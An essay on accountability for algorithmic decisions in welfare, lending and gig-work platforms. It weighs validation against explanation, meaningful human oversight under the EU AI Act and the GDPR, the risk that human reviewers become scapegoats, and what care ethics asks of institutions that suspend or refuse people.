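The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, at least in medicine, people ask for explanations when they should ask for evidence that a system works. Doctors long used aspirin and anaesthetics without knowing how they worked. Medical theories have often been incomplete or wrong, so a satisfying explanation can give false confidence. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, but a large trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

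London thinks a hospital should rigorously test a diagnostic system on its intended task and use it if it does better than the alternatives. This is a good reply to the claim that following an unexplained recommendation is arbitrary. The radiologist who disagrees with the software could reasonably defer to it if careful trials showed that it was usually right when the two differed.

Part of the case for explanation holds even in medicine, because validation can miss errors that a readable model exposes. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, yet the prediction would have looked accurate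 in a test on the same records. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models trained on the records was a set of rules they could read.

London's argument is also harder to apply to loans and benefits. A biopsy can show whether the software was right, even when it reported no tumour. A bank learns whether the people it approved repay, but never finds out whether those it refused would have. Its accuracy figures are therefore least informative about the applicants with the most reason to complain. And while doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, a bank can profit from a rule that turns away many reliable borrowers.

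Even excellent accuracy figures would not explain an individual decision. A benefit claimant who knows only that the software is right 97 times in 100 cannot show that hers is one of the other three cases. To do that, she needs to know that the software relied on an old payroll record.

Validation may justify the choice of model and weights to the claimant, which a personal explanation cannot do. Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. An agency would also need a new public process when it changed a model so much that it effectively changed the rule. The claimant's lawyer could use the dossier to ask whether anyone had tested the software on people who had just lost their jobs. The claimant would still need her own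 letter to learn about the payroll record.

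## The view that meaningful human oversight restores accountability

Defenders of human oversight think an office can use software it does not fully understand and still answer for the results, as long as the oversight is meaningful, which means that a supervisor has the understanding, authority and time to change a result. For example, a letter that traces a refusal of welfare benefits to an old payroll record helps the claimant only if somebody at the welfare office can act on it. Much of the debate is about how much the supervisor needs to understand.

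### Control without following the computation

The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" but did not agree on what the term meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and argued that having a human present is not enough. Someone whose only job is to press a button when a light comes on takes part in the process without controlling it.

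Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons for acting differently, and if the process was the person's own. A person may fail the first requirement because of addiction, or the second because of brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions.

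The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the background rather than the animal. The housing-benefit software fails in the same way, because it responds to whether a database lists a job rather than to hidden income.

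The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers developed the idea of tracing for cases like the drunk driver, who is in no state to avoid the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases involving several people and machines. A pilot may have to defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split second, but he should have checked beforehand that the cockpit would let him do his duty, and the designers should have made that check possible.

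An opaque system could meet both conditions, because neither requires anyone to follow each step of the computation. Tracking concerns how the system behaves across a range of situations, which an office can test by changing the facts of a claim and checking the result. Tracing requires someone to understand the system's abilities and effects, as a driver may know how far her car travels before it stops without being able to explain the electronics in its brakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that machine-learning systems can qualify if they respond reliably enough for the purpose.

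Showing that it passes is harder. The program would have scored perfectly on a test set in which every wolf stood in snow. The example comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, an explanation tool that highlighted the snow. An office that cannot interpret its model has to think of the misleading cases itself or use a tool like LIME to look for them. It can also avoid using the software for cases it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and an office could likewise send every claim from someone who has just lost a job straight to a caseworker.

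Tracing can fail even when nobody is careless. In one of their military examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is a responsibility gap. A vendor's engineers and a welfare office's director could easily divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way.

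The account is of limited use to a claimant for two reasons. First, it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, and that person might be a developer who will never hear of her. The developer may be culpable for a bad design and still be unable to say why her claim failed. Second, someone can have meaningful control and use it for bad aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. A minister who ordered software that refused as many claims as possible would also have meaningful control over it. Everyone would know whom to blame, so this is not a defect in a theory of accountability, but it means that a system under meaningful control can still be unfair.

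### Four conditions for the person in charge

A caseworker who approves refusals needs more than a knowledgeable person somewhere in the chain. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe what the supervisor herself must have in order to reduce the risks of a system. Their team includes Kevin Baum, who argued for giving managers a system's reasons. They name four conditions, and a caseworker could lack any of them:

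| Condition | What the supervisor needs | A caseworker who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects | She can click "disagree", but the refusal goes out anyway |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to avert it | She sees the fraud score but not the date of the payroll record |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and carry it through | After eighty files she is too exhausted to concentrate |
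| Fitting intentions | The aim of doing the job properly | Her bonus depends on savings, so she no longer looks for mistakes |

A useless "disagree" button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An unattractive option is different, because a caseworker who faces an awkward talk with her manager if she overrules the software still has the power to overrule it.

Her knowledge does not have to be complete. She can do the job without knowing the model's parameters if she knows that payroll records run late, that a late record raises the score, and whom to call for a current one. Sterz and colleagues think explanations of the software are one of several things that can help her, along with training and experience of the subject.

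They take moral responsibility to require the first three conditions together, so an office cannot make a caseworker responsible just by giving her the title of reviewer. Suppose she receives 90 proposed refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which gives her five minutes for each. If a call to a former employer takes fifteen minutes, she could make at most 30 calls a day, and only by leaving the other 60 files unread. She knows what to do and has permission to do it, but she doesn't have time to find out what she needs to know about most claimants.

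Some obstacles are less visible than a heavy caseload. A reviewer who sees a high score first may notice mainly the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues also warn that a duty to report each override can discourage overrides, because reviewers may keep their doubts to themselves if they fear they could not explain them. An office rewards agreement if approving a refusal takes one click and reversing it takes a page of justification.

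They admit that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave the conditions vague, and they do not say how effective oversight must be for a given job. This is reasonable in a general theory, but it gives an office wide latitude to call its own review effective.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, obliges the companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

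- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, these duties now start on 2 December 2027.

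Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the Act, except fitting intentions, which have little direct equivalent there. They also note that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, although understanding the input can matter just as much. In the refused claimant's case, a caseworker could interpret the score perfectly and still miss that it came from an old record.

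The duty concerning automation bias is also odd, because being aware of a bias does not stop it, and much of the cause may lie outside the software. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the welfare office decides whether the caseworker gets 90 files a day or 30. It is also unclear how an inspector would tell whether the caseworker is aware enough of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. Technical standards may supply some of the detail, but Sterz and colleagues expect that the courts will have to settle what "effective" means.

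### When a score is the decision

The same problem arises under the GDPR, where a decision may count as automated even though a person signed it. In the SCHUFA case, a German bank refused a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for the applicant. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

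The judges wanted to prevent a gap in the applicant's protection. If the bank alone had been treated as making a decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank about the scoring, and the bank did not know how it worked. SCHUFA knew how the scoring worked but would not have had to explain it.

By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision on a benefit claim even though a caseworker signs the refusal, depending on how caseworkers use the score. If they depart from it in one case out of five, after reading the file, they can plausibly say that they decide. That is much harder to say if they depart from the score once in five hundred cases. The Court set no figure, so national courts will have to draw the line.

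British law has become more permissive. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the GDPR's general ban on purely automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person and offer the safeguards that the GDPR requires under its contract and consent exceptions, including human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for especially sensitive data. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token signature does not remove these safeguards.

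The main difference is when a person looks at the case. A British lender can let its software refuse an applicant and have a person review the decision only if she objects. This concentrates reviewers' time on disputed cases, which is sensible if most refusals are correct. But it depends on applicants objecting, and those who do not know that a refusal is wrong, or who are used to losing arguments with institutions, may never do so.

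### The reviewer as scapegoat and as cover

In a 2019 article, the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less weight to the automation, which had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

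A caseworker whose name is on 90 refusals a day is in a similar position, and so is the radiologist with 72 seconds per scan. An experiment with drones suggests that such people may not see themselves as responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. Outsiders who see only a signature may still hold them responsible. The paper recommends that designers give overseers a real chance to prevent bad outcomes as well as better information, which fits Sterz and colleagues' view that knowledge without causal power is not enough.

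Elish is mainly concerned with unfairness to the operator. The policy researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that a weak reviewer also harms the public. He examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency that would hesitate to adopt an error-prone system may go ahead because a human will check the results. If the human cannot catch the errors, the promise of review has made things worse, since the agency would otherwise have had to fix the system or do without it. When someone is harmed, the agency can blame the reviewer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's statement that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

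Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, likewise warn that an overseer without training, competence or authority could be worse than no overseer. They add that many overseers have no clear guidance on when to override a system or how to take into account information the system lacks.

Green proposes moving the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence and decide whether to approve the algorithm's use. For the housing-benefit software, this would mean testing caseworkers on realistic files, some with outdated records, before any real claimant received a refusal.

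Green's argument depends heavily on whether people can catch a system's errors, which is an empirical question. His demand for evidence in advance is sound either way, because an agency with good reviewers should be able to produce it. Institutional approval has its own weakness, because it applies to the policy as a whole, and a majority may approve a harsh system because few of them expect to claim housing benefit. It also gives the claimant nobody to talk to about her own case, so it can supplement a competent caseworker but not replace one.

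### Being informed and being in control

Wilson and colleagues similarly criticize careless use of the phrase "human in the loop". They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it makes a system look good without saying what the human does. They argue that the phrase fits some robots, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can join that loop. A system that scores benefit claims has no such loop. In everyday speech, a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" is only keeping you informed. The phrase can therefore lead readers to imagine that a person controls the system when that person may only be told the result.

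The paper recommends asking what effect the human has on the decisions and whether any evidence shows it. These are good questions, but the paper does not measure how often companies mislead people about the human's role. Its plans for further research include surveys and observing reviewers at work.

Their point about the missing circuit suggests a practical improvement. If a caseworker overrides the software because a record is out of date, and nobody tells the vendor, the next claimant will face the same error. An office would come closer to a real loop if it reported overrides to the vendor and its contract required the vendor to investigate them.

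### Written reasons and audits

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this criticism and reply that it applies to bad oversight. Sterz and colleagues make this point, and their discussion of bias suggests that the caseworker could read the file and form a view before she sees the score. They cite evidence that making people think about a case first partly counters their tendency to follow the machine's answer, though users also like the system less.

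Requiring the reviewer to write down her reasons would let a manager or a court see whether she had considered the claim. She would have to do this whether she agreed with the software or not, since otherwise agreeing would be less work than disagreeing. A sentence such as "the record dates from March and the employer confirms that the job ended in April" shows that somebody checked. "Consistent with risk indicators" gives no evidence of a check, and an office that found this phrase in hundreds of files would have reason to doubt its review process. Writing proper reasons takes time, and five minutes per claim would not be enough.

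An office can also audit how often its reviewers overrule the software, but the figure is easy to misread. Suppose the software proposes 2,000 refusals, and a careful second look at a random sample suggests that 10% of them, or about 200, are wrong. If the caseworkers overrule only 20, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors, which is strong evidence that the review is failing. If they overrule 200, the total matches the number of errors, but they may still have picked the wrong files. If only 50 of those refusals were wrong, the caseworkers missed 150 mistaken refusals and reversed 150 correct ones. A low override rate can reveal a failing review when errors are known to be common, but a higher rate does not prove that the review is good. The office needs the second look as well, and it should not set a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by reversing files at random.

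Caputo proposes that American courts defer to agencies with properly audited AI systems, which would give an agency a reason to collect such figures. He argues that one evaluation of a system can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. This is an advantage over written reasons, which someone must produce for each decision. He also reports that American agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI while the government was cutting its expert staff. An audit that recommended more caseworkers might therefore change little.

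### Practised judgement

Wood and Rebera (2026) offer a different reply in their July preprint, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They think a skilled person can learn to use an opaque system responsibly, much as a handler gets to know a dog. The handler cannot see what the dog is thinking but learns from small signs what it is about to do and when a task is beyond it. They also believe that people can notice what matters in a situation even when they could not have written a rule for it beforehand.

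Their examples are mostly military, and they argue that, other things being equal, people should not use an opaque system. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up, so they think a commander should delegate to such a system only if she would otherwise run out before making all her critical decisions. If she still has plenty left at the end of the day, she has delegated too much. They offer this rule partly to answer the fear that people who rely on machines lose their skills, though they concede that it does not fully protect a narrow skill that is always the first to be delegated.

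The rule suits a battle better than a welfare office. A caseworker who followed it would have almost no judgement left for the last files of the afternoon, and those claimants deserve the same attention as the ones she saw in the morning. The comparison with animals also assumes that the handler finds out when the dog was wrong. A caseworker seldom learns that a refusal was a mistake, because many people never appeal and the results of appeals may go to another department. She could develop the familiarity that Wood and Rebera describe if the office sent her those results and the vendor did not keep changing the model. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks.

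Practised judgement is also hard to explain in written reasons. Wood and Rebera value it because nobody can reduce it to rules, and an experienced caseworker may well sense that a file is wrong before she can say why. Her suspicion is a good reason to stop and telephone the employer but a poor one for refusing a claim, since a claimant who is told only that an expert had a feeling about her file has no more to appeal against than one who receives a score.

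## What care ethics asks of AI-mediated decisions

A caseworker with enough time and authority can reverse a refusal that rests on an out-of-date record. If the record is right and the refusal follows the rules, she has nothing to reverse, but the claimant still cannot pay the rent. Care ethics is a moral theory that starts from that claimant's situation. It puts relationships, needs, vulnerability and context first, whereas most modern moral theories start from impartial principles. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin recommend it as a remedy for moral distance. It began forty years before their paper, in a dispute among psychologists about how people learn to reason morally.

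### Gilligan, Noddings and Held

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through six stages. A child begins by avoiding punishment, later tries to please other people, and may eventually judge by universal principles. Alegría (2025) explains in *Ética del cuidado y nuestras obligaciones morales con los geográficamente distantes* that the reasoning becomes more abstract as people advance, and that the highest level requires impartial judgement. Kohlberg based the stages on a study that followed 84 boys for twenty years. On his scale, women often seemed to stop at stage three, where being good means helping and pleasing others.

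Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in her 1982 book *In a Different Voice* that the scale was at fault. Her best-known example compares how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, answered one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, in which a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that would save his wife's life but that he cannot afford. Jake says he should, because a life is worth more than property. Amy thinks that Heinz should not steal the drug and that his wife should not die. She says that if he went to prison, he could not get more of the drug when his wife fell ill again, so he should talk to people and find another way to raise the money. Kohlberg's scale places Amy about a full stage below Jake. Gilligan thought that Amy was answering a different question, about how Heinz could help his wife without damaging the relationships they both depended on, while Jake was asking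 which claim outranks the other. *Contemporary Ethics of Care* describes this outlook as a concern to avoid deserting, hurting or isolating people.

Gilligan also wanted to study choices people really faced. Gilligan (2017) recalls in *In a Different Voice*, an article with the same title as her book, that her research began with Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft. She later interviewed women deciding whether to have an abortion. When she submitted her first paper on the subject, a student-run journal offered to consider it if she rewrote it from a neutral standpoint and in the passive voice. According to NYU Skirball's *Disrupting the Story* (2026), she answered by repeating the title.

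Later research suggests that men and women differ less in moral reasoning than Gilligan first claimed, as EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan* (2024) notes. This weakens her psychology more than the ethics that grew out of it, because Amy's question may be a good one even if women are not more likely than men to ask it.

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings analyses care as a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring gives the other person her full attention, tries to take in how things are for them, and then turns her energy from her own projects to their needs. The relation is complete only when the cared-for responds in some way, as a baby does by settling. In a passage reproduced in Thompson Rivers University's *Feminist Ethics*, a parent who hears an infant cry first shares the feeling and comforts the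 infant, then works out what is wrong. Fraud-scoring software reverses that order by classifying the problem before anyone has met the person.

By Noddings's standard, few officials could care for the people whose files they handle. The philosopher Virginia Held's version of care ethics is easier to apply to institutions. In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), she treats care and justice as different values that people need together. Justice protects fairness and rights, while care builds trust and responds to need. Held regards care as more basic, since no child would survive to claim rights without it. But she also thinks care needs justice, for instance to stop a family from leaving all the work to its daughters. On this view, a welfare office should keep its entitlement rules, but how its staff apply them to a frightened claimant also matters morally.

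### Four phases of care

The political scientist Joan Tronto did the most to apply care ethics to institutions. With Berenice Fisher, she defined care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. In *Sobre los cuidados*, a Spanish extract from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto (2008) objects to Noddings's model of care as a relationship between two people, usually a mother and child, because it makes care look naturally private. Yet in a study of 186 non-industrial societies, mothers were the sole carers in only five.

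Fisher and Tronto divide care into four phases. In *Moral Boundaries*, each has its own virtue. A meal service for people with AIDS shows how they fit together:

- Caring about is noticing a need, such as that some patients are too weak to shop. The virtue is attentiveness.
- Taking care of is accepting responsibility for the need and organising a response, by raising money and finding volunteers. The virtue is responsibility.
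- Care-giving is the direct work of meeting the need, which here means cooking the food and taking it to people's homes. The virtue is competence.
- Care-receiving is the response of the person helped, and it is how the others find out whether the care worked. A patient may want to feed himself, though the volunteer would finish sooner by doing it for him. The virtue is responsiveness.

The order of the phases explains why a care theorist asks who attended to a person before asking who is to blame. Nobody can take responsibility for a need that nobody has noticed, and people in comfortable positions can often avoid noticing. Tronto calls this "privileged irresponsibility". One of her examples is an employer who says he pays his cleaner the going rate, but never asks whether she can support her family on it or who looks after her child while she works. He hasn't refused to help, because the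 question has never come up. Someone looking for a person to blame might therefore find nobody, even though the child is still without care.

Establishing blame can also take years, but a driver who has lost her income needs somebody to notice within days. And if the decision was correct, there is nothing to blame anyone for. Blame still matters, since a manager who had good reason to look and chose not to may be culpable.

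### The four ideas applied to AI

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin take four ideas from care ethics and apply them to their university and Amazon examples.

- Interdependent relationships: people live in networks of others who depend on them. The student with the sick parent is an example, because her grades do not show who depends on her.
- Context and circumstances: the same figure can mean different things. Former Amazon managers said that the company's largely automated system took too little account of what drivers faced on the road.
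- Vulnerability: a decision can hurt some people much more than others. A student with an attention disorder may do badly in some subjects and well in others, so an average would hide both facts.
- Voice: the people affected should be able to speak and have someone listen, as Amazon's dismissed drivers could not.

They contrast voice with autonomy. A company respects a driver's autonomy if it publishes its terms and leaves him free to accept them or work elsewhere. Voice requires a listener as well as a speaker, so a complaint form that nobody reads would not provide it.

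Villegas-Galaviz and Martin warn against treating the four ideas as a checklist. But in an earlier chapter, *Ethics of Care as Moral Grounding for AI*, Villegas-Galaviz turns similar ideas into questions for the people who develop and deploy a system. They should ask whose voices it silences, whether it removes circumstances that could matter to a later decision, and whether it uses people's vulnerabilities as variables that hold them back. These questions are useful before launch, but developers can only ask them about kinds of people. No team of experts, however varied, can know that one driver's father came home from hospital last week, so the organisation that uses the software has to find that out.

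Asking such questions may not require a separate moral theory. Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Moral Distance and the Ethics of Care* describes a hypothetical driver in much the same position as Amazon's. According to the centre, a utilitarian could approve of the system if it benefits most people, and someone who goes by principles could approve if it is transparent and explainable. A care theorist would object that nobody asked about the roads, or was with the driver when he read the dismissal email. This comparison understates the objections the rival theories can raise. A utilitarian has to count the driver's distress, and someone who goes by principles can condemn a dismissal without a hearing as unjust.

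In an article on nursing, Edwards (2009) argues that care ethics is least plausible where it is distinctive, and that its more plausible versions differ too little from the "four principles" of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). This objection has considerable force, since beneficence could also lead a manager to visit the driver. But beneficence does not specify which member of staff should go, or require anyone to check afterwards whether the visit helped. Tronto's phases do both, and they can be useful to an organisation that never settles which moral theory is true.

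### One suspended driver

Suppose Leila has driven for a ride-hailing company for four years. Her father comes home from hospital, and for two weeks she keeps cancelling trips that would take her far from his flat. She cancels 31 of the 120 trips she has accepted, or about 26%. The company's limit is 20%, and its software proposes a 14-day suspension. She usually earns €700 a week and pays €220 a week to lease the car, so she would lose €1,400 in earnings and still owe €440.

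The count is correct, and the explanation she receives accurately states her cancellation rate and the limit. She asks for a review. A trained employee with the power to lift the suspension checks all 31 cancellations, finds no error and upholds the decision. Each of Tronto's phases would require something more than this explanation and review.

To care about Leila, somebody has to notice that she may be in trouble. Her cancellation rate had stayed near 4% for four years, so a sudden jump is a reason to ask what has happened. The software can flag the jump, but a member of the driver-support team would have to ring her before the suspension starts. The company learns nothing about her by explaining its decision to her. The reviewer looked at the cancellations in the record, which contains nothing about her father.

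Taking care of the problem means that somebody accepts it as theirs. That person should be a manager with a budget, perhaps the head of operations in Leila's city, because the possible responses cost money. The company could offer her only trips near her father's flat for a month, or ask the leasing firm to postpone two payments. The reviewer's job was to decide whether the suspension followed the rule, and once she had decided that it did, nobody was responsible for what happened to Leila next. If Leila can reach the manager by name, and he has to reply, the company also narrows the vulnerability gap that Vallor and Vierkant describe.

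Care-giving is the direct work of meeting a need. A support worker changes the settings on Leila's account, shows her how to log off without collecting cancellations, and rings the leasing firm. The worker needs to know how the app treats drivers, and a former driver might do this better than someone reading from a script. Tronto classes giving money as "taking care of" rather than care-giving, because somebody must still turn the money into food or a clean bed. That distinction matters less than usual in Leila's case, because money would meet much of her need. But a hardship payment would not stop the cancellations from starting again the following Monday.

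Then somebody has to find out whether the arrangement worked. If Leila earns only €250 in her first week of local trips, the company has solved its problem with cancellations, but most of Leila's problem remains. The support worker would have to ask her how it went and be free to try something else. A formal review ends when the decision is made. It would also miss patterns that follow-up calls could reveal, such as thirty other drivers suspended that month who were looking after a relative.

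Leila may still lose her account for a time. The passengers she left waiting at night had needs too, and an ethics of relationships has to include them. If a passenger had reported an assault, the company would be right to block the driver first and call them afterwards. Care ethics does not rule out every suspension, and Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, treats conflict between people's needs as normal.

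A company could reply that it sells rides and is not a care institution, and Tronto's own definition of care excludes putting a new product on the market. This reply has some force against the hardship payment and the follow-up calls, which a welfare office owes more clearly because it exists to meet need. It has much less force against the first telephone call, because the company is about to take away two weeks of somebody's income, and anyone doing that has a reason to find out how the loss will affect that person.

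### Fitting a pattern and attending to a person

Machine learning arguably also suits care ethics. People have long explained the world by general laws, which leave out most of the detail. A model that predicts house prices may instead use hundreds of details, from the number of bedrooms to the distance from a café, without reducing them to a simple rule. Care ethics is also wary of general rules. When five friends share a restaurant bill, an equal split seems fair until we learn that one of them is short of money, another is a billionaire, and the first would feel humiliated by charity. With five other friends, the right answer may be different. The model itself cares about nobody, but people who grow used to a technology that succeeds by keeping the details might become more willing to accept a morality that does the same.

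The resemblance is real, but a fraud model uses the details of Leila's record to find out which past drivers had similar records. If 80 out of 100 of those drivers turned out to be cheating, she gets a high score. Villegas-Galaviz objects that such a system judges people by whether they fit a pattern built from earlier data. Even a pattern with 300 inputs instead of three may contain nothing about Leila's father. A support worker who asks an open question can learn something that nobody had thought to record, and can change the question after hearing the answer.

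Prediction and care also have different purposes. A developer keeps an input because it improves the prediction. If family illness did not help to predict fraud, a developer would have good reason to drop it, even though it might be the most important fact about what Leila needs. Including it would not turn the prediction into care, because the company could use it either to offer her shorter trips or to get rid of her before she became unreliable.

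Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), states the complaint from the point of view of the person judged: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She adds that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This goes too far. A doctor who knows that a drug helps nine patients in ten has a good reason to offer it to the next one, and an experienced caseworker also relies on people she has met before. Comparing a person with others becomes a problem when it is all anyone considers.

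### What people owe one another when the machine is right

Susienka's main argument is that something would be missing if an AI system set a prison sentence or refused to pay for life-saving treatment, even if the system always reached the same conclusions as human experts.

The missing element would be "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply because they are persons, whatever they have achieved. Susienka thinks that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires another person to endorse the decision for that individual, aware of what it will mean for them. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability, and a judge who only reads out the system's sentence does not do it either.

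A defendant can go unrecognised even when the judge is easy to identify and the sentence is correct. This problem differs from a responsibility gap, which usually concerns who answers for a mistake. Susienka limits the argument to relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient, judge and defendant, or fellow citizens.

The person who hands over the decision also loses an occasion to question the rule being applied. Judges who apply a harsh law to the defendant in front of them are more likely to keep asking whether the law is right. Susienka fears that if people delegate enough of these decisions, they will stop feeling responsible for how their society treats its members. She doubts that giving a human the power to override the system would be enough, because that person would face strong pressure to agree with it. She concludes that people have a right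 to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

Her argument explains why a defendant might feel wronged by a correct sentence from a machine, but it gives less support to a right to a human decision than it might seem to. A judge who deals with a case every four minutes may not feel the weight of deciding any of them. If people are owed recognition, the defendant should have a right to a judge with enough time to see who the defendant is, and a law could require a human signature without securing that time.

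Assuming equal accuracy also leaves out the hardest choice, which is between recognition and more accurate decisions. Suppose a careful doctor picks the right treatment for 90 patients in 100 and the software for 95. Most patients would probably want the software's choice, even if the doctor who delivered it felt nothing. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people with experience of biased courts may prefer an AI judge. She does not say how many more wrong decisions would be acceptable for the sake of recognition. In many cases nobody has to choose, because the doctor can use the software, form her own view of its recommendation for the patient, and tell him the decision herself.

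### Does care favour those who are near?

Amy's concern for Heinz and his wife is easy to admire, but concern for the people around us can exclude everyone else. Alegría cites the political theorist Seyla Benhabib's example of a mafia family, whose members care devotedly for one another but treat outsiders with contempt. Noddings accepted a version of this limit, denying that we have moral obligations to people far away, because they cannot complete the relation by responding to us. She also feared that sending money abroad would distract from hungry children in the next town.

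If obligations end where personal contact ends, then a manager who never meets the drivers owes them nothing. This is awkward for an argument about moral distance, because it makes distance an excuse rather than a problem. Alegría mentions a thought experiment by John Cottingham that shows what is wrong with this view. Pressing a button that mutilates a person would be as wicked if the person were across town as if they were in front of you.

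Alegría replies that obligations come from relationships, which don't require personal contact. Trade, shared institutions and history also connect people, and these ties create duties of different strengths. She draws on Tronto's distinction between substantive responsibilities, which follow from a formal fact such as being a parent, and relational ones, which arise from how people's lives are actually connected.

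This answers the objection well for a platform. A director in Amsterdam may never meet a driver in Lyon, but the company sets the driver's terms, takes part of her fares and can stop her income, so the connection is strong. The reply is weaker as a general theory. Alegría also holds that everyone depends on everyone else in some way. If so, requiring a relationship excludes nobody, and the difficulty is deciding how strong each tie is. That may require an impartial principle, which is one reason to keep Held's combination of care and justice.

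### Cost, paternalism and surveillance

Whether an organisation can give individual attention to large numbers of people depends on the decision. Suppose a platform has 50,000 drivers and suspends 2% of them each month. If support staff spend 45 minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, the work takes 750 hours, or five people working 150 hours a month. At €30 an hour, that costs €22.50 per suspension, compared with the €1,400 that Leila stands to lose. An employer with 20,000 applicants for 100 jobs would need 15,000 hours to spend 45 minutes on each. It could still let applicants explain gaps in their work history, and have someone read the explanation before the software rejects an applicant because of a gap.

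Institutions also cannot rely on affection the way a good family can. Tronto argues that they have to be explicit about the purpose of their care, who holds power, and how they will adapt to different people. She gives the example of a frail woman who refuses to move into assisted living because the homes do not allow dogs. The homes treat everyone alike, but for her the rule would remove one of the things that make life worth living.

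Attention can also become interference. A manager who hears about Leila's father might decide that she needs a rest and keep her suspended for her own good. Tronto counts paternalism among the main dangers of care, and considers it a warning sign when an institution takes people's needs as given. Her remedy is a recognised place where the people affected can dispute what they need. This is only a partial solution, because she also observes that staff tend to treat suggestions from the people they look after as obstruction. Leila would be safer if she could refuse the help without losing her right to appeal.

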